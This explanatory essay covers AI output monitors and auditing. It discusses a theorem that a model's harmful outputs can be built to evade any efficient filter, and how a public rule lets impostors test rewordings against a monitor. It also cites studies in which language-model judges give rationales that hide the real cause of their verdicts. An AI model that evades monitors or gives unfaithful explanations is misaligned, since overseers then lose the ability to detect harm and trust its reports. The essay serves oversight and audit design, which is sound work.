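Their theorem about output filters is that for any language model *M*, there is another model *M′*, about as fast, and a standard of harm under which the outputs of *M′* are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of *M*. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A filter is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

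The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation. The best-known kind asks for this number:

```
r^(2^t) mod n,   where n = p · q
```

Here *p* and *q* are secret primes, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Take *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver who knows only that *n* = 77 starts with 2 and squares it ten times, taking the remainder each time, and gets 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and an enormous *t*, the creator's shortcut is still quick, but the solver has to do the squarings one after another.

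Ball and colleagues construct a model whose outputs look ordinary but are harmful in a way that only solving a time-lock puzzle would reveal. They also prove related results about prompt filters. One uses time-lock puzzles and applies to filters that run much faster than the model. Two others apply to every polynomial-time filter but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. These two require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, or public-key encryption.

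The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that any model in use resembles it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, and that output filters are trivial to build when harmful output is easy to recognise, such as a reply with ten digits in a row. The theorem shows that no filtering method is both efficient and reliable for every model and every kind of harm, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model.

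### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's paper is *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two hypotheses about problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms.

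Ball and colleagues don't rely on any of these hypotheses. They need certain problems to take longer than polynomial time, which is a weaker requirement than needing them to take exponential time. For example, 2^√*n* grows much more slowly than 2^*n* but still outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Methods for factoring large numbers in less than exponential time already existed, and engineers chose encryption key sizes accordingly. Knodel (2026) makes the general point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption about hardness doesn't necessarily break an encryption scheme.

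News in December bears more directly on the puzzles. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring, as a possible stopgap. The discoveries remain unpublished. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two reactions. Filippo Valsorda infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a different method, and that RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, who says he was briefed, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too.

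The puzzle above also depends on factoring being hard, since anyone who can find *p* and *q* can take the creator's shortcut. Ball and colleagues cite other time-lock puzzles based on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on encryption based on specially structured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers found the work offered no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

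As of early December 2026, no published result contradicts the assumptions behind Ball and colleagues' theorems, though the unpublished discoveries leave RSA in more doubt than a month earlier. If someone did break RSA, a filter could solve the puzzles in Ball and colleagues' main construction, but it would still have no general way to recognise other harms that take a long computation to detect.

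## What an auditor can check

No bank can prove that its monitor will stop every impostor, so a regulator will want to check what the monitor does. The regulator may ask to see the rule, the reason for a particular verdict, or the monitor's overall error rates, and one of these can be easy to check when another is not. A regulator can read the pattern `[0-9]{10}` and see why it blocked a reply, but can't learn from it how many account numbers went out spelled in words. Anthropic has published the categories its classifiers enforce and the classifiers' measured error rates, but the score behind a single block doesn't identify the category that caused it.

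### What a blocked reply leaves behind

Suppose the assistant writes "Your account number is 4471902835." to a caller who has given only a name, and the monitor blocks it. Depending on the policy language, the record might look like this (the score and the rationale are invented):

| Monitor | Record of the block | What an auditor can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | `[0-9]{10}` matched "4471902835", characters 24 to 33 | Everything, by running the pattern again |
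| Grammar, checked by a parser | Parse failed at the first word: found "Your", expected "The" or "I" | Everything, by running the parser again |
| Formal rule | Step 2: "reveal" is true, "verified" has not occurred, remaining formula is false | The logic, by recomputing it; the labels, by reading the conversation |
| Trained classifier | Score of 0.93 at token 9, threshold 0.8 | That the saved classifier gives this score |
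| Policy-reading model | "The caller gave only a name, and the reply states the full number. Label: 1" | That the stated facts are true and the policy forbids the reply |

The failed parse is an exact record, but it gives an auditor little information, since a harmless reply such as "Your branch opens at nine" would leave the same record. A constrained decoder leaves even less to check, because the model never writes the forbidden reply. The bank could log which tokens the decoder masked, but that wouldn't show what the model would have gone on to write.

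The formal rule leaves the most useful record, but that record is incomplete. In TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, the record, or witness, includes only the steps at which the formula changed. If the labeller missed a successful identity check, the formula didn't change at that step, so the witness omits the turn that would show the block was wrong. An auditor should therefore read the whole conversation as well as the witness.

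A customer who contests a block also needs to know which rule the bank applied. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Vaccaro et al. showing that people who contest automated moderation need consistent explanations tied to specific rules, so it has the monitor cite entries from a versioned rulebook. The version matters if the bank has edited its policy since the block. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that decides eligibility under legislation and, with each decision, cites the section and quotes the law. When the model that drafts the rules leaves out a citation, the system picks the clause closest in meaning, which is occasionally the wrong one.

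Records are poor evidence if the bank can quietly change them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people responsible for them. *PolicyLLM* uses a hash chain to make tampering evident. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Each log entry includes the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from there on. A bank that controls the whole log could still hide a change by recomputing every later hash, unless the regulator regularly copies the latest one. The chain also can't show that an entry was correct when the monitor wrote it.

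### Whether a written rationale is evidence

A written rationale is the easiest of these records to read, but it may be the least reliable. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning because it believes people need to understand how the model reasons to use it well. OpenAI warns that this unrestricted reasoning can include hallucinations, so an auditor might read a justification based on a rule the bank never wrote.

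An auditor would find that error by comparing the rationale with the policy, but would find it harder to detect a sensible rationale that had nothing to do with the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the evidence that determined the verdict, and rationalised if it persuades people by citing features that didn't determine it.

Researchers have produced rationalised explanations on purpose. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models chose between pairs of answers with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Swapping the labels changed some verdicts, consistently in favour of the newer date, but the explanations didn't mention the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found similar behaviour with a wider range of labels, although the models sometimes acknowledged a label when judging factual answers. These experiments used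 models such as GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current ones. Choosing the better of two answers also depends more on taste than deciding whether a reply contains an account number.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied monitor models that write out their reasoning before they classify a text. When the model regenerated its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Na also trained a probe to predict the verdict from the model's internal state just before it answered, then applied the probe to earlier points. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached.

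The first result is weak evidence for this, because someone who works out a sum twice should get the same answer both times, even though the working produced it. The probe is better evidence, but it comes from small models that apply fixed harm categories. Na expects reasoning to matter more for policies with several steps. The bank's rule is one of these, because the monitor must combine what the reply reveals with who has passed the check.

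Some rationales contradict their own verdicts. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found monitors that identified a harm in their reasoning and then returned "safe", and others that described a text as harmless and returned "unsafe". An auditor can catch these contradictions by reading the rationale and verdict together. But a rationale can also agree with a wrong verdict. In the paper's comparison of training methods on harmful requests, a standard method called DPO scored higher than the paper's own method for consistency between policy, rationale and verdict (9.65 against 9.36), but slightly lower for accuracy (an average F1 of 80.7 against 81.6).

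*Follow the Norm* (2026) defends rationales as audit evidence even if the model writes them after reaching a verdict. It argues that accountability has always rested on the explanations people give, since nobody can observe their thoughts, and that a rationale still reveals the model's priorities. The argument has some merit. A bank clerk who refuses a request has to give a reason, and the bank can judge whether it is a good one. But the bank can also hold the clerk to that reason in the next case, whereas a monitor may give a different reason the next time it reaches the same verdict.

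An auditor can treat the rationale as a set of statements to check. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which covers banks' money-laundering alerts, checks whether each cited record exists and contains the names and amounts attributed to it. It also checks whether the main reasons for escalating an alert rest on at least one rule and one fact about the case. These checks would expose a rationale that cites a made-up identity check, but a well-supported reason may still not be what caused the verdict.

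To test whether the stated reason caused the verdict, the auditor has to run the monitor again. If the stated reason is that the caller hadn't passed the identity check, the auditor can add a successful check to the record, and the verdict should change to "permitted". The auditor can also change the rule and keep the conversation fixed, as in the PolicyShiftGuard tests. *SingGuard* (2026) trains its monitor on cases of this kind. Changing something irrelevant, such as the caller's name, should leave both the verdict and the explanation unchanged. A regulator can't run these tests from the logs alone, so it also needs access to the monitor.

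### How many clean tests are enough

Records of blocked replies can reveal false blocks, but a missed reply triggers nothing and leaves no such record. To estimate the miss rate, an auditor has to test the monitor on replies already known to be forbidden. Suppose the monitor misses a share *p* of forbidden replies and the auditor tests it on *n* of them, chosen independently. The monitor catches them all with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

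```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n,   because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

The auditor needs about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 tests without a miss to show that the monitor's miss rate is below 0.05 percent. If the monitor misses once, the auditor needs about 9,500 tests to show the same thing.

An auditor who samples ordinary traffic instead can get a clean result that is only weak evidence that the monitor works. In the earlier example, a bank's assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, ten of them forbidden, and the monitor misses two of the ten. If the auditor draws 6,000 replies at random from those the monitor passed, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of containing neither miss. A clean sample would support the claim that fewer than 0.05 percent of passed replies break the rule, but 0.05 percent of a day's replies is 50, and the assistant writes only ten forbidden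 ones. Without a monitor, the bank would still have a 54 percent chance of a clean sample.

The auditor needs forbidden replies, and those are rare. At ten a day, the bank would need 600 days to collect 6,000, even if its staff found every one. The bank will probably have testers or a language model write them, and the bound then applies only to replies like the ones they write. The tests also have to be independent. Six thousand rewordings of one trick may amount to little more than a single test, because the monitor is likely to treat them alike. The bound also doesn't cover an impostor who searches for replies the testers didn't think of.

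Overall figures also depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Na compared a small classifier with a monitor that reasons before giving a verdict, and their average F1 scores were almost equal, at 82.9 and 82.1. When each was limited to flagging 1 percent of harmless items, the classifier caught 44.8 percent of the harmful ones and the reasoning monitor caught 10.1 percent. The regulator should ask for results at the threshold the bank uses.

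### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

A customer who doesn't know the rule can't argue that the monitor misapplied it or that the rule is bad. Amer and colleagues add that users who are told a filter exists still don't know what they have lost, and that a restriction might suppress the argument that would expose its flaws.

Publishing a rule also lets impostors read it. Sharma and colleagues list the categories that Anthropic's classifiers permit and restrict, but "omit certain details to preserve system security".

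The policy language affects how much disclosing the policy helps an attacker. Someone who has the bank's pattern has the whole monitor and can privately test rewordings against it. The same is true of a classifier's weights. A prose policy reveals less, because the attacker still has to find out how the model reads it. Publishing the temporal rule does the bank almost no harm, since knowing that the identity check comes first doesn't help an impostor pass it. A policy may not stay secret anyway, as happened when ChatGPT's users worked out the blocked names by trial and error.

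The bank could publish the rule and show the thresholds and test cases only to its regulator. Amer and colleagues likewise think people can review what a monitor excludes without making dangerous material public.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a hosting service that removes or restricts content as illegal or against its terms to give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). According to *Statement of reasons*, a summary by the software vendor Logora, the statement must give the decision, the clause or legal ground for it, the facts, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.

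This duty covers "information provided by the recipient of the service", which means what users post. The bank's assistant wrote the blocked reply, so Article 17 doesn't appear to apply. If a hosting service used a similar monitor to remove users' comments, it would have to say which clause the comments broke. The service could easily trace a matched pattern to a clause, but a score alone wouldn't be enough to identify the clause.

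*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A log can meet this requirement without explaining each verdict. The requirement hasn't taken effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law in July, and Mondaq reports that it moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. As originally adopted, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and financial institutions to keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

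Whether this applies to the bank depends on what its assistant does. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The bank's assistant probably falls outside the creditworthiness entry if it only answers questions about accounts, but could fall within it if it also helps decide on loans.

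### Writing an assurance

Whatever the law requires, a bank that tells customers its assistant is safe should say exactly what it is promising. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy name the errors it accepts and how often they may occur, the kind of use and the kind of attacker those figures assume, and the people who will review wrong verdicts. They also want the operator to separate what it has proved from what it has measured and what it merely expects. For a bank that runs its pattern before the identity check and a policy-reading model throughout, the assurance might read:

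```
RULE       No reply gives an account number, in any form, to anyone but
           its owner, or to its owner before the identity check.
PROVED     No reply sent before the check contains ten digits in a row,
           provided that every reply passes through the monitor.
MEASURED   The monitor missed none of 6,000 forbidden replies written by
           independent testers (95% upper bound: 0.05%).
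TOLERATED  Up to 1 miss in 2,000 forbidden replies of the kinds tested,
           and up to 1 false block in 200 permitted replies.
USE        Text chat in English with personal customers.
ADVERSARY  Callers who know the customer's name and address and make up
           to 20 attempts. Not tested against automated attacks.
REVIEW     The complaints team can overturn a block within one working
           day and can suspend the assistant.
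```

The bank's lawyers will probably object most to the line about tolerated errors, since the bank would be admitting that some account numbers may reach strangers. The last line is of little use unless the complaints team has the information and time to use its powers. Amer and colleagues warn that adding a human approval step is not enough by itself for responsible oversight.
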